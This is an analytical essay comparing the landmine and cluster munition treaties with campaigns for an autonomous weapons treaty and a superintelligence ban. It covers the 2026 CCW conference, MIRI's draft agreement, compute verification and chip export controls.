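The Mine Ban Treaty has lost most of its support among the members with the strongest military reason to want mines. Russia has land borders with six NATO members. All six belonged to the treaty at the start of 2025, but only Norway still does. Ukraine, also among the neighbours Russia threatens most directly, remains a member but claims to have suspended its obligations.

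These reversals are the best evidence so far that many governments joined because they saw little use for the weapon. Finland refused to sign in 1997 and joined only in 2012, when a war with Russia seemed remote. Membership still had costs. Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million mines because of the treaty, and they must now pay to replace any they want back. The governments that withdrew had honored their commitment, but they abandoned it when the threat grew much larger.

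The five withdrawals are also not independent tests, because four governments announced their recommendation together and Finland followed within weeks. Each knew that the others were likely to leave, which made leaving less damaging diplomatically and perhaps made staying harder.

Across the whole membership, 161 of the 166 states, or 97 percent, did not leave. This more favourable figure proves little. The complete list in the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) includes Pacific island states, the Holy See and dozens of other countries that have no hostile army on their borders and give up almost nothing by keeping the ban.

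Norway and Lebanon are more informative, because in both countries the ban kept some value despite the military threat. Norway borders Russia, as do the states that left, and the United States once stored mines there for its defence. But that border is short and remote. Norway's government also led the campaign against cluster munitions and hosted the talks that produced the mine treaty, so leaving would have been unusually embarrassing. Lebanon joined while Israel was attacking it, but it has suffered for decades from mines and submunitions left by others, and the treaty gives it a claim to clearance assistance.

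No member outside Russia's neighbourhood has yet followed the five in leaving. The countries that left did so openly and gave the required notice, and most other members still treat anti-personnel mines as a weapon that a government must justify or deny using. But apart from Norway, the members that expected they might have to fight Russia decided that they could justify using them.

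## What advocates of an AI halt take from these bans

Two groups of campaigners treat the mine and cluster munition treaties as precedents for AI. One wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The other wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI that would surpass human intelligence in every domain, at least until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Superintelligence does not yet exist. The treaties more closely match the first aim, which concerns a conventional weapon, the laws of war and the same forum, which works by consensus.

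### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Campaigners for an autonomous weapons treaty mostly want to copy how the earlier treaties were negotiated. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for a moratorium on developing and using such weapons, and the debate soon moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By 2021 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was accusing a minority, including the United States and Russia, of using the CCW's consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". Amnesty International called for a process outside the CCW, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, and Human Rights Watch recommended the same in a 2022 report.

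Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard lawyer who also works for Human Rights Watch, wrote in Just Security (2023) that such a process would start from a shared goal and a deadline, as the Oslo Process did. It would also allow voting, which removed the threat of a veto in the Oslo Process even though nobody called a vote. Campaigners and survivors could attend, whereas in May 2023 Russia insisted on removing observers from informal CCW sessions over the objections of 21 countries. Docherty thought the UN General Assembly could offer much the same advantages, as it had for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

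Her evidence on the effects of the cluster munition treaty has held up less well. She cited NATO states' refusal to send Ukraine cluster munitions, but President Biden approved the first shipment that July.

The ICRC (2026) also cites the mine and cluster munition treaties, but its example of early action is the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned them before they were widely used. States adopted that protocol in October 1995, at the same Vienna conference that failed to tighten the rules on mines. A consensus forum can therefore ban a weapon in advance if no major power badly wants it. Autonomous weapons do not meet that condition because, according to Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the United States promises in its 2025 national security strategy to dominate the field.

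The proposed treaty would also be more complicated than the mine ban. Many supporters want two tiers, a prohibition on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* reports that states still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier. The mine campaign avoided this problem by refusing to distinguish good mines from bad ones. The Convention on Cluster Munitions did make distinctions, but it based them on features an inspector can check, such as the weight and number of submunitions. "Meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners propose for autonomous weapons, depends partly on how soldiers use a system in battle.

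Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, a paper published by Thailand's foreign ministry, gives three reasons why a decade of campaigning against autonomous weapons has not matched the success of the Ottawa Process. Mine injuries were visible, while the harm from autonomous weapons was only anticipated. Campaigners disagreed among themselves because their leaders wanted roboticists to drop arguments about arms races and concentrate on civilians. No permanent member of the Security Council has broken with the others, as France and Britain did over mines. The first reason applies less as the weapons reach the battlefield. The third is probably the most important, since the British and French decisions made it easier for other American allies to join.

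### The CCW conference of November 2026

Supporters of negotiations on autonomous weapons went to the CCW's review conference with more votes than opponents of mines or cluster munitions had ever had in the CCW. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members (55 percent). A majority vote could have started these negotiations in 2026, though it probably would not have produced a ban on mines in 1996 or on cluster munitions in 2006.

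The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under the consensus rule. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law covers the weapons.

Members instead gave their group of government experts another two years to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. This is some progress, since the previous mandate covered only the "elements" of an instrument. The Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate. The campaign had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. September's figure of 76 used a stricter test, so the difference does not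 mean that 22 governments changed their minds.

The ICRC responded by repeating its call for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had already urged states in November 2025 to use the conference to start negotiating "with all those who are willing to do so", which suggests a process outside the CCW or in the General Assembly. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty in Geneva and could lead such a process. Four of them helped lead the cluster munitions process as members of its core group. But Jurist mentions no invitation like Canada's in 1996 or Norway's in 2006, and the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until the end of 2028.

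An outside treaty would probably begin without the main military powers. More than 60 countries endorsed a blueprint on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor, and the United States and China were among those that refused. Hiebert advises middle powers to write the rules anyway and preserve them until the military powers see their value. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns against a "ban or bust" view of the talks, because that view can hide points on which states already agree.

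### Who cites the bans for superintelligence

Advocates of a superintelligence ban cite the landmine and cluster munition treaties less often than those on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons or the ozone layer. One exception is Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, who argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* in February 2026 that Britain should lead the effort because it had played a central role in several treaties, including the one on landmines. This overstates Britain's role, since it had promoted a control regime for self-destructing mines and renounced anti-personnel mines only four months before delegates adopted the treaty. Hunt uses the treaty as evidence of British diplomatic skill, and does not argue that a coalition could prohibit superintelligence without the major powers.

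Des Browne's proposal is closer to what the mine campaigners did, although he does not mention them. His *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI in 2026, calls for Britain to ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition for a worldwide ban. Belgium and Norway followed the same order with cluster munitions. As defence secretary in 2008, Browne insisted that the British army needed the M85 submunition. He now advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, according to RUSI's *Lord Des Browne*.

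A group of Canadian MPs and senators wants Canada to negotiate an international ban with verification, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. Other advocates want middle powers to bind themselves first and then use trade restrictions and sanctions to get the superpowers to join.

The British government has shown no interest in going first. When Hunt proposed an international moratorium in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, a minister replied that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones supported Hunt and offered the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent. The protocol did not reach universal membership until 2009, though he said that every country signed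 it within two years (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

### Victims and predictions

The landmine campaign began with evidence from patients. Surgeons had counted amputations before anyone drafted a treaty, and researchers could check the campaign's claims in hospitals and villages. Because superintelligence has no victims to count, the case against it depends on warnings from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and on the argument that nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers.

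Governments have sometimes acted on predictions. They banned blinding lasers early, and part of the case against cluster munitions concerned what would happen if more armies used them. But in both cases the injuries were easy to understand, and the war in Lebanon had shown what cluster munitions did. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, expects the threat from superintelligence to become clearer with time, and in *The Coalition* (2025) it hopes this will happen soon enough for governments to act. If the first disaster could not be reversed, governments could not wait for it to show them the danger, as the war in Lebanon did with cluster munitions.

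The mine campaign's reversal of the burden of proof is easier to reuse. Browne and more than 800 other public figures signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is public consent and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Developers would then have to show that it is safe, much as the campaign demanded that armies show a need for mines. But armies had few records of what mines achieved, whereas AI companies can point to products that people already use. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is intended to meet this objection by preserving access to current AI applications considered safe.

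### When one country stays out

A government that stopped laying mines made its own fields safer whatever Russia or China did, so the Mine Ban Treaty could do some good with 122 signatories and without the largest powers. If the same 122 countries prohibited superintelligence, they might achieve very little, because the United States and China lead in both AI research and computing power. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based there, but the company could move its research abroad.

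MIRI accepts that a single reckless project in a country outside the agreement could cancel out every member's sacrifice. It adds that a partial halt could make matters worse, because careful developers would slow down while careless ones went ahead. The record of states outside the weapons treaties is discouraging, because they showed the most restraint when it required little of them. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage would have a much stronger motive to continue than most armies had to keep mines.

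Aaron Scher of MIRI disputes that such an advantage exists. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he argues that a nuclear weapon helps its owner against an enemy, while a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill them too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further, arguing that any country that understood the danger would want to join a treaty and help enforce it.

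If governments believed this, the comparison with mines would favour a ban on superintelligence, since a state threatened by invasion has a rational reason to want mines. But the argument works only on leaders convinced of the danger. MIRI itself expects that the prospect of winning will attract some powerful actors so strongly that nothing will deter them. Its draft treaty therefore allows members to move from sanctions to cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, to destroying hardware. Neither weapons treaty allows its members to use force against countries that refuse to join.

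### How anyone would detect a breach

The Mine Ban Treaty could work with weak verification because a single breach usually did limited harm. A secret stockpile, for example, hurts few people until soldiers lay the mines. With superintelligence, a single undetected project could cause the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

Some of the evidence would be hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that the data centres used to train advanced AI consume as much power as small cities, and cites researchers who followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, replies in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that inspectors cannot examine an AI model as they would a reactor. Both points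 are correct, since a satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes an agreement that would monitor any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations and prohibit any above 10²⁴. Inspectors would have a lot to find, because the agreement would cover clusters with the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary servers and could not be spotted by satellite. The draft therefore relies on registering chips, moving them to monitored sites, interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and carrying out challenge inspections on a 24-hour timescale. A country that left would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and members could still act against it afterwards. By contrast, the Mine Ban Treaty lets a member at peace leave after six months and rebuild its stock.

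### Chips, companies and national laws

The strongest reply to the objection about non-members is that chip supplies can be controlled. More than 50 countries have made anti-personnel mines, but the most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of firms. Miotti and MIRI both describe a supply chain in which Nvidia in the United States designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their circuits. South Korean companies also supply much of the memory. A coalition of middle powers could therefore cut off new chips even to American developers. However, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all rely on the United States for security, and Washington could retaliate against each of them separately.

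Such controls would gain time, but how much is uncertain. Amir points out that within a year of tighter American restrictions, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing chips that the controls were meant to keep it from making. MIRI answers that China is still making slow progress in copying the whole chain, and that chips already outside the coalition would gradually wear out. Miotti warns that within a few years, better algorithms could reduce the computing power required so much that monitoring becomes impossible.

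Pressure on companies and investors is likely to achieve less than it did with mines. Motorola could renounce mine components because they were a minor product. Miotti quotes Sam Altman describing OpenAI as "before anything else … a superintelligence research company", so an investor who objects to superintelligence objects to the company's main purpose. Textron stopped making cluster munitions mainly because it had lost its customers, and MIRI's proposal to ban imports of AI services from non-members would put similar pressure on AI companies.

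Restraint by one company can also fail if a competitor takes the work. Hiebert gives the example of Anthropic, which refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon barred Anthropic from doing business with military contractors. OpenAI reached a replacement deal the same day, although it said its terms would keep its models out of weapons.

National laws could help bring about a treaty, but they might not last long on their own. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, says that individual countries should immediately pause training the most powerful AI systems, starting with the United States, but that nobody can expect them to hold back for long unless others follow. MIRI thinks that if the leading country stopped alone, the country in second place would catch up and carry on. The American ban on mine exports lasted 22 years partly because other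 countries' exports posed little threat to the United States. A law halting AI development would probably need a clause tying its duration to what rival countries did.

Even a short-lived law could expose drafting problems. Belgium's parliament discovered only after passing its first mine law that the army could keep 120,000 mines, because the law did not cover storage. Legislators who tried to define superintelligence or limit computing power would probably find comparable gaps before a treaty repeated them. A Just Security article on Canada's AI strategy also recommends national rules until a treaty is possible, but concedes that middle powers have little control over the most extreme risk.

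### Starting with the United States and China

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 begin with the countries that stayed out of the weapons treaties. The table compares them with the two that begin with middle powers. Miotti starts with American law, while Scher and colleagues start with an agreement led by the United States and China. Guerreschi leads a coalition for an AI treaty modelled on the 1946 Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons. He is trying to persuade about a dozen people who he thinks could get President Trump to lead a treaty with China.

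| Proposal | First step | How it would spread |
|---|---|---|
| Browne | Britain prohibits development at home | A coalition works for a global ban |
| Canadian MPs and senators | Canada seeks negotiations | An international ban with verification |
| Miotti | The United States prohibits development at home | An agreement whose members use export controls and sanctions against violators |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China lead a coalition | Members share supervised computing; outsiders lose access to chips |
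| Guerreschi | Trump and China's leaders agree to lead | A global treaty |

The content of the first American law also matters. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres because it would not directly address the danger and developers could still build dangerous systems. They want the law to prohibit superintelligence itself.

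American law could reach the leading developers in a way no middle power's law could. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable models, and the company had to disable them for everyone. An order against training could presumably take effect just as quickly. Five months earlier, in a speech reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones had called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because she did not expect the United States to regulate AI under Trump. The June order shows that the administration will restrict AI when it sees a security threat, but the order limited who could use the models, not what companies could develop. It also did not cover rival systems, and Amir notes that the same vulnerability could already be reproduced in those.

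Starting with the two leading powers would also bring back the veto that mine campaigners left the CCW to escape. MIRI's draft creates an executive council that decides unanimously and initially consists of the United States and China. For superintelligence, this is hard to avoid, since a halt that either country rejected would probably fail. MIRI finds none of the usual arms control analogies satisfactory and instead compares its plan to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union. It concedes that critics could object that the threat from AI is less clear and less external than an invading army.

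Amir doubts that the United States and China could trust each other enough to pause. He would begin with rules that he thinks benefit each side whatever the other does, such as requiring a person to authorise lethal force. At the November conference, however, the United States and Russia would not agree even to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, which complicates his argument. They were unwilling to promise to keep people in charge of their own systems, though they may still do so.

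Amir sees middle powers mainly as hosts and drafters. Canada is one candidate, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a report on a meeting of AI policy specialists in Ottawa. Austria did similar work when it circulated a draft mine treaty in 1996, but the governments that voted on the final text had already committed to a ban. Middle powers that drafted a treaty on superintelligence would still have to persuade the two countries whose participation matters most.
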